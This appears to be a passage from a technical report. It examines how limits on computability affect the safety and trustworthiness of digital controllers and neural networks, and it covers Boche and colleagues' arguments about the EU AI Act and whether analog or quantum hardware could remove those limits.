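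Comparisons with a tolerance bring the same idea into safety proofs. Bohrer and Platzer (2020), in *Constructive Hybrid Games*, developed a logic in which a proof that a controller can achieve its goal also provides a program that does so. For two real numbers $f$ and $g$, such a proof can't assume that a program can determine which of $f < g$, $f = g$ and $f > g$ is true. It can use a test with a tolerance $\delta > 0$ instead, which returns one of

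$$f < g + \delta \quad\text{or}\quad f > g.$$

Both are true when $f$ lies between $g$ and $g + \delta$, so either answer is correct in that range. But this weakens the guarantee. For example, a car that should stop at position $g$ may be guaranteed only to stop somewhere between $g - \varepsilon$ and $g$.

Bohrer and Platzer avoided this loss in their own example, in which a car has to stop exactly at $g$ without ever passing it. Their proof uses the minimum and maximum of two quantities instead of comparing them. If two numbers are approximately 5.000 and 5.001, with errors of up to 0.01, their minimum is within 0.01 of 5.000, even though the program can't tell which number is smaller. In the thruster problem, the shortest firing time was computable for the same reason, although the best plan was not.

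Sometimes a controller can avoid the choice by blending the actions. It could increase the braking gradually, from none at 54 metres to full braking at 52. This rule is continuous and needs no threshold. But the actions in between must be safe too. The robot heading for a post can't safely blend turning left with turning right, because halfway between them is straight ahead, into the post.

### Networks that pick the highest score

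In a network that scores its possible actions, the scores usually vary continuously with the input, and only the final selection changes abruptly. Boche and colleagues identify this selection as the non-computable part of a neural classifier. If each computed score can be wrong by up to $e$, errors can change the selected action only when the top score leads another by at most $2e$. With scores of 0.503 and 0.500, errors of 0.002 in each score could reverse the order, but errors of 0.001 could not.

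A flipped choice is harmless only where both actions are safe. Higher precision can't make both actions safe, so the engineer has to prove that they are, as Teuber and colleagues did for the cruise controller with three actions. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because a network can agree with the correct action on almost every test input and still have a tie between two actions in a state where only one is safe.

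Whether an action is safe also depends on later choices. Suppose a system advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the aircraft has 20 seconds to get 100 feet above or below another aircraft at the same height. At 10 feet per second, climbing or descending for 10 seconds is enough. But if small errors reverse the advice every second, the aircraft never gets more than 10 feet from its original height, even though each piece of advice in the first 10 seconds would have been safe if the pilot had kept following it.

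A safety invariant excludes this. Let $h$ be the height difference in feet and $s$ the number of seconds left, and require

$$|h| + 10s \ge 100.$$

At the start, both directions preserve the invariant. With 9 seconds left and a height difference of 10 feet, only the direction that increases the difference does. From then on, the network must score the safe direction clearly higher, or a monitor must block the other one. Hysteresis could make the aircraft settle on a direction earlier. VerticalCAS already uses a different network for each current advisory, so its designers could add hysteresis by training each network to favour the advisory in force. However, the system would then take longer to correct an advisory that was wrong from the start.

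## Do these limits breach trustworthiness requirements?

Several mathematicians argue that the limits on computability are also a legal problem. Laws on AI require systems to be transparent and accurate, and on this view a digital computer can't fully meet these requirements when its task isn't computable.

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2025), in *Mathematical algorithm design for deep learning under societal and judicial constraints*, start from three principles found in debates about regulation. Algorithmic transparency means that lawmakers, operators, users and other affected people can see which factors determine an algorithm's decision. Algorithmic accountability concerns who is responsible when a faulty decision causes harm. The right to explanation entitles an affected person to know all the relevant factors and what form they took in that person's case. Boche and colleagues regard transparency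 as the basis of the other two. An explanation makes a single decision transparent, and nobody can assign responsibility for a decision without knowing what produced it.

To express transparency mathematically, they describe a task as a function $f$ from inputs to correct outputs. The inputs of $f$ are all the factors that ought to matter, so anything else that affects the result is a hidden factor. One possible hidden factor is how the input is represented. A program receives a real number as a sequence of approximations, the $k$th of which is within $2^{-k}$ of the true value. A distance of exactly 52 metres could validly arrive as 52, 52, 52, … or as 51.5, 51.75, 51.875, ….

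Suppose a controller reads only the first approximation and brakes if that value is below 52. It keeps its speed for the first sequence and brakes for the second, although both represent the same distance. Boche and colleagues call a digital implementation transparent only if every valid sequence for the same input leads to the same result.

### A theorem that is nearly a definition

Their main theorem is that an algorithm with a transparent digital implementation can compute $f$ exactly when $f$ is a computable function. If an implementation is not transparent, some input $x$ has two sequences that lead to different results. Since $f(x)$ has only one value, at least one result is wrong, so the program doesn't compute $f$. The rest follows from the definition of a computable function, which requires a correct answer for every valid sequence.

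The theorem therefore adds very little to the definitions, under which "this task has no transparent solution" means the same as "this task is not computable". So no transparent algorithm solves the medical-imaging problems whose exact solutions no program can approximate. The relevance of this result to a court or a regulator depends on whether the defined property is what people want when they ask for transparency, and there are reasons to doubt that it is.

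A program can be transparent and still get the task wrong. A controller that always brakes gives the same result for every sequence representing a given distance, and so does one that increases its braking gradually between 54 and 52 metres. Neither has a hidden factor, but neither follows the rule "brake below 52 metres, otherwise keep your speed", which no program can follow for every real distance. When $f$ isn't computable, a digital computer can still be transparent, but it can't also be exactly correct.

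A program can also be safe without being transparent in this sense. The controller that measures the distance to within 0.5 metres and brakes if the reading is below 53 isn't transparent, because at a true distance of 53 metres its action depends on which approximation it receives. But both actions are safe between 52 and 54 metres, and an investigator with the recorded reading could say exactly why the car braked.

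The property also doesn't make a decision understandable. A trained neural network is a computable function, so by the theorem even a network that nobody can explain has a transparent implementation of its own input-output rule. Boche and colleagues recognise this, and call the property a minimum requirement to meet before any analysis of the network's inner workings. The example of the 53-metre controller suggests that it isn't always required.

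The definition captures one real problem. On a graphics processor, a network's output can depend on which thread finishes first, which is clearly a hidden factor. This problem is unrelated to non-computable functions, though, and engineers can remove it by fixing the order in which numbers are added.

### The argument about the EU AI Act

Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) write in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act* that using digital hardware to implement decisions about physical processes "does not satisfy trustworthy requirements". They add that legal requirements such as transparency and the right to explanation may therefore be impossible to meet. They don't analyse the wording of any article of the Act.

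Part of their evidence is the theorem that no program can classify every real input correctly if two classes touch. The rest is their proof that, for any training program, number of examples and permitted error, there is a network whose weights the program can't recover to within that error, whichever examples of the network's behaviour it receives.

A network with three neurons shows how this can happen:

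$$s_k(x) = k\left[\max(0,\,x) - 2\max\!\left(0,\,x-\tfrac{1}{k^2}\right) + \max\!\left(0,\,x-\tfrac{2}{k^2}\right)\right].$$

Its output is a spike of height $1/k$ and width $2/k^2$, and zero everywhere else. As $k$ grows, the spike gets lower but its sides get steeper, with slope $k$, so the network needs larger weights. The training examples stay within fixed limits, because the inputs come from a bounded range and no output is above 1. The weights that a computable training program produces depend continuously on these examples, so they are bounded too. For a large enough $k$, the program's weights will be far from the right ones.

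This failure is harmless for a controller because safety depends on the error in the commands, while the theorem measures the error in the weights. With $k = 1{,}000$, a program that misses the spike and returns a network with zero output has the wrong weights, but the network's output is never wrong by more than 0.001. Boche and colleagues also conclude, correctly, that no program can always recover the exact input-output function, but a safety case rarely needs an exact copy.

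Their positive result about training is no more practical. They prove that a program can recover the network exactly if all weights and data are whole numbers. But the proof chooses one training example whose input encodes the weights, which no engineer could do without already having the network.

Boche and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that some ways of stating the task avoid the impossibility. They also call their notion of trustworthiness, which is based on verifiably correct answers, "rather strict", and say that other notions are easier to put into practice.

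### Digital twins and the peak between the samples

Some of the same researchers also connect computability with trust through digital twins. A digital twin is a computer's description of a physical object, kept up to date with measurements and used to predict or control the object's behaviour. It has integrity if it matches the object in the properties that matter for the task. *On the Need of Analog Signals and Systems for Digital-Twin Representations* (Boche, Böck and colleagues, 2022) shows that integrity can depend on how the computer describes the object, even when every description is complete.

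They study band-limited signals, which contain no frequencies above a fixed limit. If such a signal dies away over time, its samples at regular intervals determine it completely, including its values between the samples. With one sample per unit of time, and only finitely many samples that are not zero, the signal is

$$f(t) = \sum_k f(k)\,\frac{\sin \pi(t-k)}{\pi(t-k)}.$$

A safety decision may depend on the signal's peak. A radio transmitter, for example, distorts its signal and disturbs neighbouring channels if the peak is too high, whether that peak falls on a sample or between two.

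Small samples can hide a high peak. Suppose the two middle samples are both 0.1, and the samples on either side alternate between −0.1 and 0.1. Halfway between the middle samples, every term in the sum is positive. With $N$ samples on each side, the signal there has the value

$$0.1 \times \frac{4}{\pi}\left(1 + \frac13 + \frac15 + \dots + \frac{1}{2N-1}\right).$$

| Samples on each side | Largest sample | Value halfway between the middle samples |
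|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

The sum has no upper limit, so a long enough signal can have a peak of 1 however small its samples are.

Boche and colleagues compare two digital descriptions of such signals. One approximates the samples, each to within a stated error. The other approximates the whole curve to within a stated error at every moment. Each description determines the signal uniquely. A program can compute the peak from the approximate curve, because the error in the peak is never larger than the largest error in the curve. But no program can compute the peak of every such signal from the approximate samples.

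The proof again uses the halting problem. For each program $n$, Boche and colleagues construct a signal that is zero if the program never stops. If the program does stop, the signal has a peak of at least 1, and the later the program stops, the smaller the samples are. A computer can approximate the samples by running program $n$ for a while, since the samples must be close to zero if the program hasn't stopped by then. But if the computer could also compute the peak, it could determine whether program $n$ ever stops.

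The same is true of the highest output a filter can produce from an input that never exceeds 1, which engineers use to check whether the filter is stable. Here the guarantee covers the sum of all the errors in the samples, but that still isn't enough. Boche and colleagues use filters whose samples' absolute values add up to 2, while the highest possible output grows without limit.

The paper concludes that a digital twin stored as samples lacks integrity for these tasks, although samples are the standard description in digital signal processing. Before engineers rely on a twin, they should prove that a computer can find the quantities they need from its description. That is good advice, but the phrase "need of analog signals" in the paper's title goes further than the result, because the description that works is also digital.

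The example signals are also very long. To hide a peak of 1 behind samples of 0.01, a signal needs more than $10^{67}$ samples on each side, which would take far longer than the age of the universe at a million samples per second. If a signal has at most two million non-zero samples, the error in its peak is at most about ten times the largest error in a sample. A 12-bit converter, with an error of at most 1/8,192 of its range, would then give the peak to within about 0.12% of that range.

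Another remedy is a guarantee about the total energy of the error instead of the largest error in any one sample. Boche and colleagues prove that a program can then convert the samples into the curve. The two million samples of 0.1 have a total energy of 20,000, so such a guarantee would prevent a computer from treating them as silence.

### Permission to go and orders to stop

Böck, Boche and Fitzek (2025), in *Continuously Ordered Hierarchies of Algorithmic Information in Digital Twinning and Signal Processing*, define two kinds of integrity for safety decisions. A program has GO integrity if the required safety condition holds whenever the program gives permission to proceed. It has NO-GO integrity if it raises an alarm whenever a dangerous condition holds. Their example is a group of moving vehicles or robots that must stay a minimum distance apart. A program that never gives permission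 has GO integrity, and one that always raises the alarm has NO-GO integrity, but Böck and colleagues point out that either policy means not operating the system.

These definitions allow a program to be cautious, which makes them much easier to meet than transparency. The cruise controller that brakes unless it has confirmed a distance above 52 metres has GO integrity at every distance, even though it doesn't follow the original rule at exactly 52 metres, where it never confirms that the distance is greater.

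Böck and colleagues also warn that a proof about an algorithm in exact arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the condition holds when its floating-point version allows the system to proceed. Szász and colleagues found the same problem in neural-network verifiers.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest technical requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 13, these must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must receive instructions that cover, among other things, its tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. This transparency concerns what deployers know, and they can know how a controller behaves near 52 metres even if it is not exactly right there.

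Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and the provider must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions. Declaring a level would have little point if the law required a correct answer for every input. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", which again implies that some errors will occur.

Article 15 comes closest to the mathematical property when it requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity over their lifetime. A controller that always chooses a safe action, with a known tolerance, seems to meet this requirement even if it brakes on one occasion and not on another at the same distance, though a lawyer could argue otherwise.

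The Act's right to explanation, in Article 86, is also narrower than the principle Boche and colleagues start from, which requires an explanation to include every relevant factor. Article 86 covers certain decisions that seriously affect a person, and entitles that person to an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

Articles 13 and 15 don't apply to high-risk systems yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, delayed their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Cars and aircraft remain largely under their own laws, so the two articles wouldn't apply directly to the cruise controller or the collision-avoidance system in this report's examples.

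Other safety rules focus on consequences. The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires manufacturers to design control systems so that "errors in the control system logic do not lead to hazardous situations". A controller that chooses wrongly near a threshold can still meet this requirement if both actions are safe there. The car industry standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 define safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) builds on them for AI in road vehicles.

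The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning is more relevant to the numerical problems. Under it, developers should define the conditions in which a model will operate and check that the model keeps its required properties after conversion for the onboard hardware. This check concerns the difference between the real-arithmetic model and the deployed network, so a developer could fail it because of rounding. The check does not require the task to be computable for every real input.

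### From non-computable to untrustworthy

It takes several more assumptions to get from a non-computable task to an untrustworthy controller, and an engineer can often avoid them.

One assumption is that the program must produce a single correct answer for each input. Boche and colleagues define a solvable task this way in the transparency paper, but they acknowledge that a program may exist if it only has to come close to some acceptable answer, and that their definition of transparency would then need to change. The 53-metre controller is such a program. Its specification includes the declared tolerance, so it meets that specification at every distance.

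Another is that the program must handle every possible input. In the spacecraft example, no program can always find the best plan because the difference $d$ between the two thrusters might be zero or have either sign. If the manufacturer makes the second thruster between 1% and 2% stronger than the first, the best plan always uses the second one, and a program can compute it to any accuracy. In the transparency paper, Boche and colleagues accept that narrower tasks may be solvable, and describe a trade-off between generality and trustworthiness. Most safety-critical controllers have narrow tasks, since each is built for one type of car or aircraft.

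Engineers can also state the task in terms of the converter's finite outputs, which makes it computable. Boche and colleagues reply in the AI Act paper that trustworthy automation still isn't possible if the task includes the quantisation itself. For the braking rule, though, a safety margin covers the small shift in the threshold that quantisation causes.

Difficult inputs can be rare. If every distance from 0 to 200 metres were equally likely, a reading with an error of 1 centimetre could fall on the wrong side of the threshold for only one distance in 10,000. Boche and colleagues consider measuring the set of failures in this way but set the idea aside, because it gives an overall figure and they want a guarantee for each input.

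Feedback is a further reason to be cautious about relying on rarity. A cruise controller steers the car towards its desired distance and keeps it there. If the threshold is close to that distance, the car may spend hours near it, and the one-in-10,000 case becomes routine. An attacker could also seek out such inputs. For a controller, a safety margin is therefore much better protection than a low probability of encountering them.

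Boche and colleagues list several limitations of their transparency argument. In inverse problems, the equation that links the image to the measurements is known, whereas most deep learning has no such equation. Many real decisions also have no clear right answer. In the preprint of the same title, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024) said they could "formulate some general conclusions" about deep learning. In the journal version they only "try to motivate" such conclusions and add that the results may not transfer to other settings. They still think that a limit in such a well-behaved case suggests a general pattern. But the limit comes from requiring the exact minimiser, which few controllers need.

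They also concede that AI systems could succeed without meeting their standard if the systems did better than people on average, as with self-driving cars that reduce the number of accidents. They add that people may not meet the standard either, because human judgement has its own instabilities, such as cognitive biases. But they argue that such cars would still suffer from "a severe lack of trustworthiness", which could create liability problems after an accident and might ultimately keep the cars off the road.

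This prediction about courts may prove correct, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. After a crash, investigators would need to know what the controller measured, what it did and whether its designers had allowed enough margin. They can answer these questions from recorded data whether or not the original task was computable. The Patriot's clock conversion was computable, so by the theorem it had a transparent implementation. The installed program still failed, and recorded data revealed the drift.

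The liability argument is stronger against a manufacturer that promises too much. If the instructions state that a car brakes at every distance below 52 metres and keeps its speed at all others, the claim is false for at least one distance, and no software update can make it true. Two identical cars at the same distance could also behave differently, which would be hard to explain to someone injured by the one that didn't brake. A manufacturer that had declared the tolerance and proved both actions safe within it would have a much better defence.

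## Would analog or quantum hardware remove the limits?

The theorems about non-computable problems concern digital computers, so they might not apply to a machine that works directly with voltages, light or quantum states. Some of the mathematicians who proved these theorems have shown that an idealised analog computer would avoid several of the digital limits, and they suggest that trustworthy control systems may one day need such hardware.

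### A machine that stores exact real numbers

The idealised computer in these arguments is the Blum-Shub-Smale (BSS) machine, proposed in 1989. Each memory cell holds a real number exactly, even if it has infinitely many digits. In one step, the machine can add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers, or compare them and choose its next instruction according to whether the first is smaller, equal or larger. It must give its answer after finitely many steps.

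For the spacecraft whose second thruster is stronger than the first by a small unknown amount $d$, the BSS machine's program fires the second thruster for $0.9/(1+d)$ seconds if $d > 0$, and otherwise fires the first for 0.9 seconds. This machine compares all the digits of $d$ with zero in one step, whereas a Turing machine only ever has finitely many of them.

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2025) extend this to image recovery in *Inverse problems are solvable on real number signal processing hardware*. They prove that for images and measurements of any fixed size, one BSS program solves every basis-pursuit problem with real numbers. Another does the same for the lasso, which minimises $\lambda\|x\|_1 + \|Ax-y\|_2^2$.

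The proof first rewrites the problem using only polynomials. It writes each unknown $x_i$ as $w_i - z_i$, with $w_i$ and $z_i$ nonnegative, and minimises the sum of all $w_i$ and $z_i$ instead of the absolute values. It also squares both sides of the condition $\|Ax-y\|_2 \le e$. Tarski had found a method that decides whether any statement about real numbers is true, provided it is built from polynomials, inequalities and phrases such as "for every" and "there exists". A later algorithm uses this method to find the lowest value of a polynomial under polynomial conditions.

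The algorithm is far too slow for real images. With $n$ unknowns and $s$ polynomials in the conditions, the bound on its running time includes the factor $s^{2n+1}$. This factor is about two million for two thrusters and about $10^{923}$ for an image of 10 by 10 pixels. This doesn't affect the theorem of Boche and colleagues, which concerns only whether an algorithm exists.

### Square roots and sines

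A BSS machine can't compute the square root of every positive number. On any one path through its program, it only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, so its output is a fraction $P(x)/Q(x)$ of two polynomials. We can put all the finite paths in a numbered list, but not all the real inputs, so at least one path must handle infinitely many values of $x$. If its output were always $\sqrt{x}$, then

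$$P(x)^2 = x\,Q(x)^2$$

would hold for infinitely many $x$, and the two sides would have to be the same polynomial. But the highest power of $x$ is even on the left and odd on the right. A similar argument rules out sine and cosine, because neither can agree with such a fraction at infinitely many points of a bounded interval.

A Turing machine approximates all three functions easily. To find $\sqrt{2}$, it can start with a guess of 1.5 and repeatedly replace the guess $g$ with the average of $g$ and $2/g$. This gives 1.416667, then 1.414216, and the next guess is correct to 11 decimal places. A BSS machine can run the same routine, but the model's definition requires an exact answer. By that standard, it can't always calculate the straight-line distance between two vehicles or turn a robot's heading into coordinates.

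Boche and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents their method from handling the square-root lasso, in which the second term isn't squared. It also affects magnetic resonance imaging, which uses complex numbers, because the size of $a + bi$ is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. They replace this with $|a| + |b|$, which changes the size of $3+4i$ from 5 to 7, and prove that a BSS machine can solve the altered problem. They also approximate the original objective with a polynomial, but have no bound on how far the resulting image is from the true minimiser.

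Square roots can even appear in basis pursuit with real numbers. Suppose one thruster pushes forwards with strength 1 and another sideways with strength $a$, and the controller wants a push of 1 in each direction, to within a distance of 0.1. The plan with the shortest total firing time fires the first thruster for

$$x_1 = 1 - \frac{0.1\,a}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}$$

seconds. (Adding a third thruster that produces no push gives more unknowns than measurements, as in the theorem, and leaves the plan unchanged.) By the argument above, no BSS machine can output this number for every $a$, so the theorem is too strong if "solve" means producing the exact minimiser as a number.

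The BSS machine can still find a polynomial that has $x_1$ as a root and approximate that root to any accuracy. In this weaker sense, the theorem still holds and the BSS machine still differs from digital computers, which can't always approximate a minimiser. But both machines are then approximating, and the BSS machine's only remaining advantage is exact comparison.

### What exact comparison assumes

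The proof of the digital limit used numbers $d_n$ that are zero exactly when program $n$ never stops. A BSS machine can determine whether program $n$ stops with a single comparison of $d_n$ to zero, but it must first be given all the digits of $d_n$.

A BSS program may also contain any real constant, including the non-computable number $H$, whose $n$th binary digit is 1 if program $n$ stops. To read that digit, the machine doubles the number $n$ times and drops the whole-number part after each doubling except the last. The machine can therefore solve the halting problem, but only because its designer has stored every answer in the constant.

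Colbrook, Antun and Hansen showed that the machine has the same limits as a Turing machine if it receives only approximations of its inputs. Boche and colleagues object that this assumption neglects the machine's main strength, which is storing and processing real numbers without error. That is a fair description of the model, but a controller gets its inputs from sensors, and exact processing doesn't correct a 2-centimetre error in a measured distance.

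Nobody has built a BSS machine. Boche and colleagues say that the model isn't suitable for judging current analog hardware and that it is unclear how closely a device could approach it. In a 2026 article on the ethics of analog AI, Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues, including Kutyniok, state that nobody can physically build one.

### How many digits survive the noise

Real analog circuits add noise to every signal. Engineers measure this noise with the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. At a ratio of 60 decibels (dB), the signal has a million times the power of the noise, or a thousand times its voltage.

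We can convert this to bits by finding the converter whose quantisation error has the same power as the noise. For a sine wave that fills the range of a $b$-bit converter, the ratio of signal power to error power is $1.5 \times 2^{2b}$. Setting this equal to a million gives $b \approx 9.7$. These are the equivalents for some numbers that controllers use:

| Quantity | Bits | Signal-to-noise ratio |
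|---|---|---|
| Robot's speed to within 0.25, on a scale from −10 to 10 | 5.3 | 34 dB |
| Analog signal in this example | 9.7 | 60 dB |
| Output of a 12-bit converter | 12 | 74 dB |
| Single-precision number | 24 | 146 dB |

The last comparison favors the analog signal because it assumes the signal uses the full range. A signal that uses only a hundredth of the range has a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, or about 3 bits, whereas floating point keeps its 24 significant bits for small numbers too.

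Noise has no definite limit, unlike quantisation error, which never exceeds half a step. If the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from one command to the next, it exceeds five times its typical (root-mean-square) size about once in 1.7 million commands, or about once every two days at 10 commands per second. It exceeds seven times its typical size about once in 1,200 years. For the tolerance from Teuber and colleagues' example to be seven times the typical noise, the robot's speed needs about 46 dB, which a 60 dB circuit provides.

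Precision alone therefore doesn't rule out analog hardware for a simple controller. A neural network is harder to run on it, because each layer adds noise that later layers can amplify. The safety proof changes for both, since Teuber and colleagues assume a fixed limit on every error. With noise, the engineer gets a probability of failure instead of a fixed limit, as with a synchroniser. Drift from heat or ageing uses up part of the tolerance too, and unlike random noise, it can push every command in the same direction.

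Noise makes exact comparison impossible. A comparator whose noise is a thousandth of its range can't reliably distinguish between $d$ values of 0, 0.0001 and −0.0001. A digital computer with a 12-bit converter would do slightly better.

Maass and Orponen proved a general theorem about this loss for analog computers that work in steps, keep their values within a bounded range, and must give the right answer with a probability clearly above one half. Even an arbitrarily small amount of typical analog noise reduces such a computer to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. At 60 dB, a signal has roughly 800 distinguishable levels, so five signals can store about as much as 48 bits of digital memory. Noise therefore removes the infinite store of digits that makes the BSS machine powerful, but it doesn't make analog hardware useless, since real digital computers also have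 finite memory.

Designers can get more digits by splitting a number over several analog components. Six components with 16 levels each can hold a 24-bit number. Each component only needs 16 distinguishable levels, and a circuit can restore the nearest level before noise builds up. But this is digital storage in base 16, with the same rounding errors and limits on what it can compute as binary hardware of the same precision.

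### Shannon's analog computer

Claude Shannon described a more realistic model in 1941, the general-purpose analog computer. It has units that supply constants, add, multiply, or integrate a signal over time, and their outputs can feed back into their inputs. Two integrators in a loop can obey

$$y_1' = y_2, \qquad y_2' = -y_1$$

and so produce a sine and a cosine, which are beyond the BSS machine.

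In the original model, the computer must produce the exact value $f(t)$ at time $t$. It can't do this for some functions that a Turing machine can approximate, such as the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Bournez and colleagues instead let the computer's output approach the answer over time, with a known bound on the error. They proved that, on bounded intervals and with computable constants, it then computes exactly the same functions as a Turing machine. This is because a digital computer can simulate the analog one in small enough time steps, and differential equations can simulate the steps of a Turing machine.

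This analog computer therefore has no advantage over a digital one in what it can compute when both are held to the same standard of accuracy. It can't pick the best thruster for every $d$ either, which agrees with Buridan's Principle.

### Neuromorphic twins

The most direct argument for analog hardware in control comes from Boche, Böck and colleagues (2022), in *Neuromorphic Twins for Networked Control and Decision-Making*. Neuromorphic hardware imitates the structure of the brain, and a neuromorphic twin would be a digital twin that runs on such hardware. (The name doesn't guarantee anything beyond digital computing. As Kiener and colleagues point out, neuromorphic systems can be digital, analog or a mixture.)

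The task is to track an unstable process from a distance. The state changes according to

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is a bounded random disturbance. A sensor sends information about the state through a noisy channel, and a remote computer estimates the state from what arrives. The error in the estimate has to stay bounded forever, with probability one.

Suppose a system has only one state variable and every deviation grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. The uncertainty about the state grows by the same factor, and each bit that arrives can halve it, so the computer needs an average of $\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.585$ bits per step. All of these bits must be free of errors, so the relevant measure is the channel's zero-error capacity, the number of bits per step that it can carry with no possibility of a mistake.

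This capacity can jump when the noise changes only slightly. For example, a channel might transmit a 0 or a 1 and flip it with probability $p$. If $p = 0$, the zero-error capacity is one bit per step and tracking is possible. If $p = 10^{-100}$, either received symbol could have come from either input, so the capacity is zero and tracking is impossible.

Earlier work had shown that no Turing machine can always determine from a description of the channel whether tracking is possible. Boche and colleagues prove that a BSS machine can, except when the capacity exactly equals the required rate. The machine checks which of the channel's probabilities are exactly zero, then looks up the capacity for that pattern in a table built into the program. If tracking is possible, it also finds a suitable code by trying codes one after another. The proof assumes that the table exists and gives no way to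 calculate its entries. It is an open question whether one program could handle channels of every size.

Boche and colleagues suggest that neuromorphic twins may be necessary to make some systems trustworthy, because an autonomous system has to estimate its channel again whenever conditions change. But a BSS machine's exact comparison is no longer useful once the channel has to be estimated, because the machine would be comparing an estimate of $p$ with zero, rather than $p$ itself. If a million symbols arrive without an error, we can conclude with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about three in a million, but no number of symbols can establish that it is zero.

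The requirement is also stricter than a real system needs. At 10 symbols per second, a channel carries about 6 billion symbols in 20 years, so an error probability of $10^{-100}$ would never matter. The paper mentions a weaker goal, which is to track a disturbance-free process with high probability. This depends on the ordinary Shannon capacity, which varies continuously with $p$. At $p = 0.01$, the capacity is about 0.92 bits per step, well above 0.585, and a Turing machine can decide whether the goal is achievable. Boche and colleagues take this to mean that stricter goals need stronger computers. An engineer could just as well conclude that the goal should be a stated probability of losing track during the system's working life, with disturbances included.

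### Quantum computers

A standard quantum computer cannot overcome non-computability, because every function it can compute is also computable on an ordinary Turing machine. Bacho, Boche and Kutyniok (2023), in *Reliable AI*, explain that the two main models of quantum computing, the quantum circuit and the quantum Turing machine, can simulate each other. An ordinary Turing machine can simulate both if it has enough time and memory. Simulating 50 quantum bits may require tracking about a million billion numbers, which is extremely slow but still a finite calculation.

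Quantum computers can be faster, though. Shor's algorithm factorises large numbers exponentially faster than any known classical method. Grover's algorithm searches a million possibilities in roughly a thousand steps, and no quantum algorithm can do much better at this kind of search. A controller that spends most of its time on a suitable problem might benefit, but Bacho and colleagues expect some differential equations to remain extremely slow to solve on digital quantum computers.

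Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd developed a quantum algorithm for linear equations that can be exponentially faster than classical methods if the matrix has a small condition number, meaning the solution isn't very sensitive to errors. But no digital computer can calculate the condition number reliably for every matrix, so the user may not know in advance whether the algorithm will be fast.

Bacho and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the next generation of AI requires quantum computing "in both digital and analog forms". Their results don't support this where correctness is concerned, because they show that digital quantum computers have the same limits, and they describe the positive results for BSS machines as "entirely theoretical". They leave open what an analog quantum device could do, but it would also have to handle noise.

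### Energy, speed and correctness

The case for analog hardware is much stronger on energy use, and it does not depend on solving non-computable problems. A chip can store a network's weights as the conductances of resistors and apply the inputs as voltages. Each current is the product of a weight and an input, and the currents add up on a shared wire. The chip therefore calculates a whole layer where its weights are stored, which saves the energy a conventional computer spends moving them between memory and processor.

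Advocates often combine the energy and computability arguments. Cabrera, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Prosperity Internet*, propose "beyond-digital computing" to save energy and to compute what digital machines can't. They write that analog and biological systems could cut energy use a thousandfold, and ask whether BSS machines could solve the computability problem. They acknowledge that noise would remain a challenge.

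The energy saving shrinks as the required precision rises. Heat alone makes the voltage on a capacitor fluctuate with a mean square of $kT/C$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ here is the absolute temperature and $C$ is the capacitance. Each extra bit halves the permitted fluctuation, so the capacitor must be four times as large and takes four times the energy to charge. For a 1-volt signal at room temperature, a signal-to-noise ratio of 60 dB requires about 33 femtofarads ($33 \times 10^{-15}$ farads), which is easy to fit on a chip. Matching the 24 bits of single precision requires about 14 microfarads, more than 400 million times as much. A digital adder needs only one more small circuit for each extra bit.

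Speed matters less for a cruise controller, because a digital chip can already run its network in a tiny fraction of the sampling period. Kiener and colleagues give more convincing examples, such as robots that search collapsed tunnels or work in the deep sea for long periods on a small battery.

Kiener and colleagues favour digital hardware where precision and reliable behaviour are essential. Analog devices differ from one another and change with their surroundings, so they need frequent checks and recalibration. They also may not repeat a calculation exactly, so after an accident, an investigator with the recorded inputs might be unable to reproduce the controller's command, even on the same chip.

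Analog hardware removes one source of error, the wait between samples. An analog circuit would keep the robot that approaches a wall at a speed of $10x$ from ever reaching it, as long as the circuit's response lagged by less than 25 milliseconds. Many circuits respond in microseconds, but a digital controller with a short enough sampling period is safe too. Removing sampling can also do harm, as it did for the pendulum network in the verification competition.
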